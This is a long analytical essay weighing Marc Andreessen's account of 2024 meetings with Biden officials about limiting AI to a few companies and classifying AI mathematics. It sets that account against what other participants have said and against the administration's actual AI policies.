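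In the Rogan interview, Andreessen says the officials' advice was for founders: "don't even start startups". He says they gave two reasons, that "there's just no way that they can succeed", which is the forecast Horowitz had described in July, and that "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen". These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a government has no need to ban companies that are bound to fail.

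A few weeks later, Andreessen described the advice as directed at investors. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) quotes him telling Weiss that officials "said flat out to us" not to fund AI startups. He also told her that such companies were "not going to be allowed to exist". In the Douthat extract, officials announce that there will be no startups but give no advice.

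Whether these remarks were a threat depends on the reason behind them. An official who thinks small developers can't afford enough computing power might tell an investor not to waste his money, which would be blunt and possibly mistaken, but harmless. The same advice becomes a threat if the official says the government won't permit the companies, but the remarks quoted in the press in July include no such statement.

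The claim also became broader. Horowitz's July description was about who could build "big models". The later versions are about AI startups in general, most of which never train a large model and build their products on another company's. An official could easily have believed that only a few companies would train frontier models without objecting to a startup selling an AI tutor. Someone who repeated that opinion without the word "big" would say something close to what Andreessen told Weiss.

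If the firm received the advice, it did not follow it. It invested in Safe Superintelligence that September. By then it was backing Trump, so it may have been betting that Biden's officials would not be in power long enough to stop anyone.

### Classifying mathematics

Classifying research makes it a state secret that people who know about it may not publish or share. Andreessen gave his first and most alarming account of this remark in July, saying "This was verbatim", according to Fortune. He said officials told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and that the research had "vanished". They said they were "absolutely capable of doing that again for AI", that they would do it to any mathematics "leading in a bad direction", and that "it will end".

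In Andreessen's account to Weiss, officials said they would do this only if they decided it was necessary. His account to Douthat includes the same condition: "If we need to do that for math or A.I. going forward". Horowitz's account is milder still. When the interviewer in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026) asked about "plans to classify AI progress", Horowitz said one official had told him, "Yes, we can do that", and had added that the government did it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still secret.

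This claim became weaker as the men retold it, while the other two became stronger. The versions can't all be exact, and "verbatim" is best taken to mean that Andreessen was sure of the substance. Both men say that an official compared the mathematics behind AI to classified physics, and Andreessen said so in public within about two months. They are business partners who must have discussed the meeting many times, so Horowitz's account is not independent confirmation. Even so, this is the best supported of the three claims.

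By their own accounts, Andreessen and Horowitz raised the subject themselves. In July they presented the remark as a reply to their warning about bans on mathematics. Andreessen told Weiss that he had asked how anyone could lock down mathematics that was already public. He told Douthat that "we" had asked how the government could control open-source AI when it is "just math and code on the internet". Horowitz remembers making the point himself, telling the official that anyone who restricts models is "outlawing math".

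In Andreessen's accounts, the officials brought up classifying mathematics only after someone told them that a policy was impossible. They replied that the government had done something like it before. The reply was alarming, and officials who were thinking carefully about open research would not have given it. But people often claim more power in an argument than they intend to use, so the reply is much weaker evidence of a policy than an unprompted proposal would have been.

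Both men also added interpretations that are easy to confuse with the remark. Andreessen said he could not tolerate "linear algebra being declared a state secret". Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors and matrices, which neural networks depend on and universities teach to first-year students. The example was his own, and neither man says that an official mentioned it. Horowitz wondered in 2026 whether secrecy explains why fundamental physics has advanced so little since Einstein's time, though he admitted that he didn't know what the government had classified. He also said that the Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb "part for part" despite the secrecy, which would mean that the research had not vanished.

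### The unnamed officials

Neither man says in any of these versions which official made which remark. Horowitz named officials in July, including Jeff Zients and Jake Sullivan, but only as people who had agreed to see him and Andreessen. Andreessen told Rogan and Weiss only what "they" had said, and told Douthat that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core".

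TechCrunch reported that he also spoke to Weiss about young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". These may have been different people from the senior officials he described to Douthat. The difference in rank matters because a White House chief of staff who tells an investor that the government will allow only two or three AI companies is close to stating policy, while a young aide who says the same thing may be guessing or showing off.

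The number of conversations is also unclear. Andreessen told Rogan about several meetings, but his account to Douthat reads like a single exchange. He does not give exact dates, say who else was in the room or describe any document, though one might expect officials who take visitors "through their plans" to have one.

The meetings were private, which is a fair reason for leaving out names, particularly while the firm still had business with the administration. That reason became less persuasive once Biden's officials had left office and Andreessen was attributing whole speeches to them.

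### How retelling can change a memory

Andreessen's account could have changed in this way without his lying. He usually acts out the conversation, speaking as the officials, as most people do when they describe an argument they have had. He has to supply the officials' words, and it is easy to use his own conclusions. After several retellings, a speaker may also remember the latest one better than the meeting itself. In July, "cartel" was Andreessen's own term for the policy. In his December account, the officials themselves promised to protect companies from competition, as a cartel's sponsor would.

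His expectations could have had a similar effect. He told Douthat that the government's treatment of crypto companies had already shown him and Horowitz "the beginnings of what we thought was going to be applied to A.I." Someone who already has that fear is likely to hear a prediction that startups won't matter as a warning that they won't survive.

Between his interviews with Rogan and Douthat, Andreessen also condensed a series of meetings into one short dialogue, in which the plan for two or three companies, the end of startups and the classification of physics follow one after another. These remarks would have sounded much less like a single policy at the time if they came from different officials, perhaps on different days and in answer to different questions.

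The July account deserves more weight because the two men gave it only about two months after the meetings, before they had seen which parts of the story an audience would react to. They were also explaining to friends, founders and their own families why they were supporting Trump, so they had every reason to use their strongest material. If a White House official had said that AI startups would not be allowed to exist, that would have been it.

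They might have been holding back in July because Biden was still president and his agencies had power over the firm's companies. But that explains only part of the difference, since on the same podcast they suggested that the White House might be malevolent and quoted it threatening to suppress areas of mathematics.

Andreessen's July account came earlier, but it may be exaggerated. Its version of the classification remark is harsher than any he gave later, and he had a political reason to make the remark sound as bad as possible. If he did exaggerate, his December version, in which officials would act only if they needed to, may be closer to what he heard.

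### How the story spread

The July podcast drew attention mainly for the endorsement. The story about the meetings reached a much larger audience after the Rogan interview, mostly through short clips. One clip circulated on X the next day with a caption saying that the Biden administration had wanted to block free markets "similar to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), a comparison made by the person who posted it.

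By then HotAir (2024), a conservative site, was stating as fact that the government was picking the winners of the AI race. Its writer added that the government was "almost certainly" doing so for political reasons, in return for AI systems that suited the Democrats, and admitted that he had not finished listening to the interview. Elon Musk heard about another claim from the interview, that startups had lost their bank accounts, and called for abolishing the federal consumer finance agency.

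The Washington Examiner columnist wrote that Andreessen had exposed a "despotic plan" and had walked out of the door and endorsed Trump, though he waited about two months to do so. She acknowledged that his account was one man's perspective and that Rogan had asked few follow-up questions, but she believed it because of what she already thought about the Democratic Party.

Some of the sharpest doubts came from Power Line (2024), another conservative site. The writer watched the whole interview because a clip had intrigued him, and found the part about AI "not at all clear". He asked who in the administration was supposed to have laid out such a plan, and thought it improbable that anyone had.

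The interview with Weiss brought the story more coverage in December. The introduction to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* told listeners they would learn "how President Biden tried to kill tech and control AI", presenting the claim as undisputed. It also disclosed that Andreessen and his wife had been small early investors in the publication. TechCrunch was more careful, pointing out that nobody outside the meetings knew whom Andreessen had met or how the others remembered the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were milder than what he described. However, it understated those measures by calling the 2023 executive order a set of voluntary commitments. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, and Sam Altman have since commented on the claim.

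The story resurfaced on March 1, 2026, when David Sacks, the investor Trump had appointed as his adviser on AI and crypto, responded "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview. His post received nearly 60 million views. He did not explain how he knew, but added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended.

Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had tried to limit what the military could do with it. Andreessen had told the story as a warning about government control, but the clip was now useful against a company resisting that control. MRC Free Speech America then went further than Sacks and reported that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the agenda Andreessen described. Andreessen had never named them, so MRC could not have known this from his account.

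## What other participants have said

No note, email or recording of the May 2024 meetings has come to light, so the best available test of Andreessen's account is what is remembered by people who met him or would probably have known about the plan he describes. Two former officials have confirmed talking to him, but neither has repeated or flatly denied the words he attributes to the administration.

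### Who was in the room

Horowitz came closest to naming the officials on the July 2024 podcast, where he listed Jeff Zients, Jake Sullivan, Gina Raimondo "and so forth", as Techdirt quotes him. He did not say which of them he and Andreessen saw in May or which discussed AI.

| Official | Position in May 2024 | Contact with Andreessen or Horowitz | Public account of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Zients | White House chief of staff | Horowitz names him | None known |
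| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | Horowitz names him, and he confirms a conversation with Andreessen | Brief |
| Gina Raimondo | Commerce secretary | Horowitz names her | None known |
| Bruce Reed | Deputy chief of staff, who led White House work on AI | Neither man names him | None known |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI | He confirms meeting Andreessen once | Brief |

In his 2026 account to AWG, Horowitz referred to the official who said the government could restrict mathematics as "he". This rules out Raimondo as the source of that remark, but not the other four, who are all men.

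The two men did not get to see Biden. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) reported that Andreessen traced his political shift to this snub. That reason is more personal than the one he gave Bari Weiss, though both could have come from the same trip.

Visitor logs could help with the dates. The Biden White House published its logs voluntarily, a month at a time, and the White House (2024) released the 90,735 records for June 2024 on October 4. On that schedule, the May records would have been public before Andreessen told Joe Rogan the story in November. An entry can give the date of a visit, the room and the size of the group, as the John Locke Foundation's *Who's Visiting the Biden White House?* (2021) found when it searched an early batch for Senator Thom Tillis.

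But the logs don't record what anyone said. The John Locke Foundation also warned that they were "by no means complete", because the White House had given itself several exceptions. A meeting at the Commerce Department would not appear in them. An entry for Andreessen would therefore confirm a visit that hardly anyone disputes, and the lack of one would not prove that the visit didn't happen.

Officials' notes and emails would be much better evidence. Biden's White House records went to the National Archives when he left office, and under the Presidential Records Act the public cannot request them until January 2030. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department's files, so a journalist could already request Raimondo's calendar and briefing papers.

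### What the officials remember

Sullivan gave his version in January 2025, three days before he left office, when he called Axios to warn that AI could lead to catastrophe. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said a conversation he'd had with Andreessen "struck a very different tone" from the one Andreessen had described to Weiss. Sullivan recalled Andreessen telling him that a national security adviser should consider not only what might go wrong but also the advantage to the United States if AI applications around the world ran on American technology. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point".

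Sullivan's account is first-hand but limited. He gave no date, so he may have been remembering a different conversation. He described what Andreessen said to him, but not what he or anyone else said in reply. He also had a record to defend. Still, if Sullivan had personally told Andreessen that the government would not allow AI startups, bringing up their conversation with reporters would have been reckless, because Andreessen could have contradicted him the same day.

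Sullivan made other remarks in the interview that might have alarmed an investor. He said that the power of private AI companies would require "a new model of relationship" with the government, which might consist of guardrails and some government support, or of "something more ambitious than that". He did not say that the number of companies should be limited. But if officials talked this way in May 2024, Andreessen had reason to wonder what a more ambitious arrangement would involve.

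Axios also reported that senior Biden officials, speaking on background, always returned to the subject of China and were "unusually blunt in private" about staying ahead of it. Officials with that priority might well have talked about working closely with the few leading American developers, and Andreessen could have understood this as a plan for the domestic market.

Later in 2025 Sullivan sounded less interested in control. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said he had sought out investors and AI sceptics as well as the heads of the leading labs. He thought nobody knew enough about where AI was going to be "too dictating" about rules. He also listed the concentration of wealth and power among AI's economic risks, which is hard to reconcile with wanting only two or three companies. But the accusation had been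 public for months by then, and he would have known that a different answer would sound bad.

Buchanan is the only official an interviewer has questioned about the story at any length. In March 2025 he appeared on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, after contacting Klein to warn that extraordinarily capable AI might arrive during Trump's term. Klein played the account from Andreessen's Times interview, including the lines about two or three companies and no startups, and asked whether Buchanan had been part of the conversation Andreessen described.

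"I met with him once," Buchanan answered, adding that he didn't know exactly. Klein then asked whether Andreessen's description fitted that meeting. Buchanan said Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competitiveness, but did not say how he himself had replied. He then cited the competition section of the administration's 2023 executive order, its guidance telling agencies to buy AI from a range of vendors, and the CHIPS and Science Act. He said these made it "pretty clear" that the administration wanted a dynamic industry.

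Buchanan neither confirmed the words nor denied that a colleague had said them. If he had been sure that nobody had said anything of the kind, he could have told Klein so. But he may not have been at the meeting, in which case he could not know, and people who have worked in the White House are often careful about private conversations. Klein did not ask him whether anybody else on the staff might have talked that way.

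His appeal to the record is also incomplete, because in the version Klein played, officials were describing the agenda for a second term, which documents from the first term can contradict only indirectly. Near the end of the interview, Buchanan listed decisions the next administration would have to make, such as whether voluntary safety testing should become mandatory. Mandatory testing is very far from a government-controlled duopoly, but his list shows that Biden's team had not settled how much it would eventually require.

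Buchanan's most useful remark may have been his aside that "structural dynamics related to scaling laws" would push AI towards big companies, although he said the administration had worked against this. Scaling laws are the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data, which favours whoever can pay for them. Earlier in the interview, Klein had raised an argument he attributed to Lina Khan, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that America did not need to rely on a few giant firms. Buchanan had replied that the frontier would still demand huge amounts of computing and energy, with cheaper systems following behind.

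This is close to the view Horowitz attributed to the White House in July 2024, that only a few companies would be able to field big models. If Buchanan talked this way in 2025, he or his colleagues probably did in May 2024 too. His interview therefore makes it more likely that Andreessen heard a forecast of concentration, but it doesn't support the claim that officials meant to cause concentration.

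The interviews also make the remark about nuclear physics easier to believe. Buchanan listed nuclear weapons first among technologies that grew out of Defense Department funding. He said this funding had helped the government understand and shape those technologies in a way it could not with AI. Sullivan drew the same contrast when speaking to Axios. Neither man suggested classifying AI research, but officials who often compared AI with nuclear weapons could easily have thought of atomic secrecy when two investors told them that nobody can control mathematics.

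### The officials who have not spoken

Zients, Raimondo and Reed do not appear to have commented publicly on the meetings. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since former officials leave many accusations unanswered.

Raimondo's account would be especially valuable, because her department ran the reporting scheme that Andreessen and Horowitz objected to. NPR interviewed her for *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024) in May 2024, the week governments and technology companies were agreeing to voluntary safety measures in Seoul. Her call for legislation counts against Andreessen's claim that the matter was "already finished", since the administration would almost certainly have needed new laws to ban AI startups, and Congress was not close to passing any.

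If Raimondo does speak now and denies the alleged plan, she will have interests of her own. Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026) reports that she said she "would love the job" when asked about running for president in 2028, and that she argued the United States should not follow Europe on regulation. She also leads RAISE US, which helps workers retrain. Semafor's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* reports that its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Both are among the likeliest beneficiaries of the alleged plan.

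Anne Neuberger, who was Sullivan's deputy for cyber and emerging technology, joined a16z in August 2025, according to Axios' *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). Nothing suggests that she attended the meetings. But her job under Sullivan made her one of the people most likely to have heard of any White House plan to restrict AI to a few companies, and she does not seem to have publicly supported her new employers' account.

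### Whether the favoured companies knew

A plan for two or three companies to work under government control would eventually have required those companies to take part, and OpenAI was an obvious candidate. In December 2024, Weiss asked OpenAI's Sam Altman about Andreessen's account on the same podcast where Andreessen had given it.

Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes Altman on the claim that the administration had proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience: "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Weiss asked whether OpenAI and other companies had been meeting the administration to discuss such an arrangement. Altman said they had been "in a room" together, but that officials had never proposed it. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to try.

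Altman attended the May 2023 meeting at which Kamala Harris received the heads of four AI companies, along with Zients, Sullivan, Raimondo and Reed, according to the participant list published by the White House (2023). That was a year before Andreessen's visit, and Altman did not claim to have attended Andreessen's meetings. He can give a first-hand account of what officials told OpenAI, but not of what they told a16z.

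Altman also had strong reasons to deny knowing about any such plan. Andreessen was accusing the government of planning a cartel that would have included OpenAI. Admitting he knew about it would have invited antitrust lawsuits and angered the incoming president, whose transition Andreessen was advising. Mocking the Biden administration's competence carried no risk for him that month. TechCrunch noted that he and other technology leaders were giving money to Trump's inaugural fund.

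Altman did, however, criticise the Biden administration. He called it "not that effective" and said it should have concentrated on building AI infrastructure and a domestic supply chain, though he praised Raimondo. He told Weiss that safety rules should apply only to "OpenAI and a small handful of others", and that it would be a mistake to put smaller developers at a disadvantage. That roughly matches what he told the Senate in 2023, when he asked for licences above a certain level of capability.

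Altman's denial is most useful as evidence of how far any plan had got. Andreessen told Rogan that officials had described the matter as settled in May. If so, Altman, as head of the best-known AI company, would probably have heard about it by December. He may have been lying, but quite possibly there was no plan, or only ideas held by a few officials.

Buchanan made a related denial to Klein, saying it was "simply not true" that the labs had asked for the duty to share safety test results, which he called the closest thing the administration did to regulation. He said the duty had surprised the labs and that they "weren't all thrilled". He added that some chief executives estimated compliance at one day of an employee's work. As the adviser responsible for AI, he was well placed to know who had asked for what, though he was also defending his own policy.

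Buchanan went too far when he said that he had never received "discrete individual policy lobbying" from the labs, only warnings to get ready and requests for more electricity. The labs may not have lobbied him personally, but they did want particular policies. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency on live television. Earlier in the same interview, Klein had said that AI companies wanted the export controls on advanced chips, and Buchanan had not disagreed.

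Even a fully accurate denial would not answer Andreessen's claim that officials had announced a plan, because they could have thought of it without encouragement from OpenAI. Buchanan's evidence counts against the older charge of regulatory capture.

### Who supports Andreessen's account

Of the other people known to have been at the meetings, only Horowitz supports Andreessen's story. The AWG interviewer asked him only about classified research, so his not mentioning two or three companies there is not evidence either way. But the question already contained Andreessen's version, and the interviewer said afterwards that the answer was what he had assumed. This was a poor test of Horowitz's memory, particularly since he is Andreessen's business partner and has the same interests. The Revolving Door Project reports that about 40 percent of a16z's new capital in 2026 is going to AI.

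The firm has gone further in its publicity than Horowitz did. In its description of an episode posted in April 2026, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z says that Biden's team "played Manhattan Project with closed models" and that "the policy" locked American innovation behind walls, without identifying any such policy. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama model in July 2024, while Biden was president, and no official stopped it.

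David Sacks's one-word endorsement in March 2026 is second-hand at best. In May 2024 he was a private investor about to raise money for Trump. He later took over Buchanan's White House role, so he could have talked to staff who served under both presidents, but he didn't cite anyone. He was also close to the two men whose story he confirmed. In November 2025 he was their guest on a podcast that, according to a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), promised to expose the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

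Sacks was right that some of Biden's AI officials went to Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute, both joined in 2025. If either of them ever disputes Andreessen's account, their new jobs are a reason to treat what they say with caution. But the jobs are not evidence of what anyone told Andreessen a year earlier, and Neuberger's move to a16z is not evidence against him either.

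No other investor or founder appears to have reported hearing the same message. If the administration had a policy of discouraging investment in AI startups, it would have had little reason to tell only a16z. Hundreds of venture capitalists were investing in AI that spring, and many had better relations with the White House than Andreessen did. Some would have kept quiet out of loyalty or fear, but after Trump won, anyone with a similar story had a good deal to gain by telling it. If one or two officials had instead spoken carelessly in an argument with two investors, no other investors would have heard the message.

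## What the Biden administration's record shows

To carry out the plan Andreessen described and confine AI to two or three companies, the government would have needed a way to keep other companies out, probably a licensing law, and a way to stop developers from publishing model weights. The Biden administration issued many AI policies before and after the May 2024 meetings, and none of them did either. But some gave the largest developers special status, and the State Department had paid for a report that recommended far more control.

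### Competition policy before the meetings

Buchanan's main evidence against Andreessen's account was section 5.3, on competition, of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed about seven months before the meetings. Biden told agencies working on AI rules to use their powers to promote competition, including by watching for concentrated control of key inputs and stopping dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals. He also encouraged the FTC to consider new rules. Earlier in the order, he wrote that he wanted a market in which "small developers and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation".

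The money behind this was modest. The Small Business Administration was to prioritise up to $2 million in prizes for startup training programmes that taught AI, enough at 2024 prices to rent 2 or 3 percent of the chip time that Meta used to train its largest Llama model. The order also offered small companies help with business loans and a place in a national semiconductor research centre. These measures could help a company use AI or build a specialised product, but they would not have helped anyone train a frontier model. An official could have supported all of section 5.3 and still expected only a few companies to build the biggest models.

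In January 2024, about four months before the meetings, Biden's chief economic adviser, Lael Brainard, held a session on the concentration of power in AI. The White House said participants discussed who controls chips, computing power and data, how open-source models might affect competition, and the need to scrutinise partnerships and investments across the industry. Most of the 14 outside guests came from universities and from advocacy groups that want tougher antitrust enforcement. No AI labs or venture capitalists attended, and the only company there was Yelp, which has complained about Google for years.

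The antitrust agencies were moving in the same direction. Later that month the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to provide information about their AI partnerships. In early June, within weeks of Andreessen's visit, news organisations reported that the FTC and the Justice Department had agreed to divide up antitrust investigations of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Starting these investigations would have been odd if the administration had decided to shelter two or three AI companies from competition, because the companies being investigated were the most likely candidates.

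This is strong evidence that part of the government opposed the outcome Andreessen says officials described. It is weaker evidence about the people he met, because Zients and Sullivan did not run competition policy. The agencies' methods would also have done little to reassure a16z, which had complained that antitrust enforcement made startups harder to sell.

Federal purchasing policy favoured new companies too. On March 28, 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent federal agencies its first memo on using AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo recommended buying practices that "do not improperly entrench incumbents", such as choosing AI that works with more than one cloud provider. OMB was also collecting advice for a fuller memo on purchasing. It asked how to attract new entrants, including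 small businesses, according to Steptoe's *Administration Releases Guidance on Federal Use of AI*. Comments were due on April 29, the month before the meetings.

OMB finished the fuller memo on September 24 and released it on October 3, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB director Shalanda Young (2024), required agencies to take steps against vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. It also encouraged them to support a "diverse, competitive, and resilient" market. But the memo did not apply to the intelligence agencies or to national security systems, where a government that wanted a special relationship with two or three AI companies would probably have started.

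### Open-weight models

Officials supposedly told Andreessen that the days when people could release code on the internet were over. In May 2024 the Commerce Department was still working out what the administration should do about open weights. Buchanan said on The Ezra Klein Show that the White House had no answer when Biden signed the executive order, so the order asked for a study. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested comments in February and received 332. It published its conclusions on July 30, about two months after the meetings and two weeks after Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump.

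NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. An open model adds little risk if a closed model or a textbook would help a criminal just as much.

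NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open models or to rule out ever restricting them. It said one benefit of open models is that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". In a summary issued the same day, NTIA (2024) stressed that open models make AI tools available to small companies. The news site FedScoop quoted Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, praising the report for "embracing openness".

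This is nearly the opposite of the alleged plan, and it came from the department of one of the three officials Horowitz named. Two weeks would have been very little time to write such a report in response to the July podcast.

The July report was only advice to the president, however, and NTIA wanted the government to keep the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights in the future". It also suggested compulsory audits if they proved appropriate. An official who expected later models to be dangerous could have told Andreessen in May that open releases of frontier models would eventually have to stop. That would have been consistent with the July report, but a much narrower claim than saying there would be no AI startups.

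### Dealings with the leading labs

The record of whom the government consulted looks more favourable to Andreessen. The White House began its work on AI in 2023 with the heads of four companies, then obtained voluntary commitments from seven. On April 26, 2024, the Department of Homeland Security named the 22 members of the AI safety board that the executive order had created. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia got seats. No venture capital firm did. Meta was also left out, because the homeland security secretary had deliberately excluded social media companies. Andreessen, a Meta director, came to Washington the following month.

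In August the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models. The board only gave advice, mainly on protecting infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. Neither the agreements nor the board stopped other companies from building models, though anyone watching the announcements could reasonably have thought that the government had picked its partners.

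Biden set out his broader policy on October 24, five months after the meetings, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and told intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign spies who might steal from AI developers. He also made competition among American AI developers a national policy. To help "companies without experienced contracting teams" compete for defence and intelligence contracts, he asked for those contracts to be simplified, which partly filled the gap in OMB's purchasing rules.

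The memorandum has a classified annex, which, according to the public text, covers sensitive matters such as adversaries' use of AI. Outsiders cannot rule out that it also addresses the structure of the industry. But secret instructions to agencies would not have been enough to close down startups, because the founders would eventually have had to find out.

On the day of the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* that private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI, and called this something to celebrate. He was glad that taxpayers did not have to pay all the costs of training, which "can be staggeringly high". He also said the government had to ensure "fair competition and open markets".

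In 2026 a16z compared Biden's policy to the Manhattan Project. An expert at CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the memorandum the day after Biden signed it. "This isn't the Manhattan Project," they wrote, because private companies were making most of the decisions about investment and development. The speech by Sullivan, the national security adviser, supports that description. It also shows that he was thinking about the cost of frontier models, which is consistent with Horowitz's first account of the meetings.

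### The export rule of January 2025

The administration's most forceful action on AI models came on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out new controls on exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would refuse such licences by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

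The exceptions made this much less severe. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could move their own weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open ones were exempt, so every advance in open models would shrink the range of closed models subject to the controls.

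The rule's limits on chips fit an argument about incumbents more easily. They capped how many advanced chips most countries could import. A large American or allied data centre operator could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any other country. This would have suited Microsoft, Google or Amazon better than a small cloud company with one foreign project. But Nvidia and Oracle, both very large companies, denounced the rule.

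The export rule shows that the administration was willing to make developers get permission for something they did with frontier models. But the rule did not limit who could train one in the United States, and it protected the publication of weights, even though officials had supposedly said that would end. The accusation was well known by January, and officials may have wanted to avoid another fight over open models, but NTIA had taken much the same position the previous July.

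### Proposals from outside the administration

The closest match to Andreessen's description is *Defense in Depth*, a report by Gladstone AI, a small company that the State Department had hired in 2022 under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone published it on March 11, 2024, two months before the meetings. The report recommended that Congress create an AI agency and make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed. Developers of somewhat smaller models would need the government's permission. Gladstone also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

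The report carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the government, and the administration adopted none of these measures. But Gladstone had consulted more than 200 people in government, AI companies and elsewhere, so officials concerned with AI had probably heard its ideas by May. Even Gladstone's proposal would not have created a protected cartel, because a ceiling just above GPT-4 would have stopped the leaders first and given everyone else time to catch up.

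Licensing also had supporters in Congress. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including a licence before release. On May 15, the same month as the meetings, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer published the Senate's main plan for AI, which did not propose licensing. None of these proposals capped the number of companies, although an expensive licence could have kept that number small.

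| Document | Date | Status | What it meant for an American AI startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition section of the executive order | October 30, 2023 | Policy for agencies | Small amounts of help, possible antitrust action against bigger rivals |
| Gladstone report | March 11, 2024 | Outside advice | Permission needed to train large models |
| First OMB memo | March 28, 2024 | Recommendations on purchasing | A better chance of federal contracts |
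| Four senators' framework | April 2024 | Proposal for a law | Licence needed to release the largest models |
| *The meetings* | *May 2024* | | |
| NTIA report | July 30, 2024 | Advice to the president | Open-weight models stay available |
| Second OMB memo | September 24, 2024 (released October 3) | Policy for most agencies | A better chance of federal contracts |
| National security memorandum | October 24, 2024 | Policy for agencies | Voluntary testing of frontier models |
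| Export rule | January 13, 2025 | Binding regulation | Licence needed for some exports of chips and closed weights |

Apart from the reporting duty in the executive order, only the export rule would have bound AI companies directly.

### The funding of Biden's advisers

Some critics think the influence of Open Philanthropy explains why Biden's staff would have favoured a few companies. The foundation, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. Politico reported in late 2023 that it was supporting fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Politico also reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of the executive order. RAND replied that government agencies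 had asked for its analysis.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several agencies about these arrangements, claiming that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" and "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added details from government records. Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had founded a research centre at Georgetown University that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He brought in Buchanan from the same centre under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

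Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner also accepted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month.

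The connection deserved reporting because an investor in one AI company was financing institutions that supplied the president's AI advisers. But it is weak evidence for the alleged plan. The policy the newspaper links to Anthropic, restricting chip exports to China, does not stop anyone from founding an AI company in America. The newspaper's evidence that Anthropic supported the policy is a letter from 2025, more than two years after the first restrictions.

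Open Philanthropy had also been funding work on AI risk since before Anthropic existed. In Yandle's terms, most of the people it supported look more like Baptists than bootleggers. If any of them thought the government should control frontier AI much more tightly than its official policy did, they may have told visitors so, and their reason would have been fear of the technology.

### Whether a president could classify mathematics

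Andreessen's claim about mathematics depends on a comparison with nuclear physics, and the history gives it some support. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, at first voluntarily. The research did disappear from American journals, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed its absence, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

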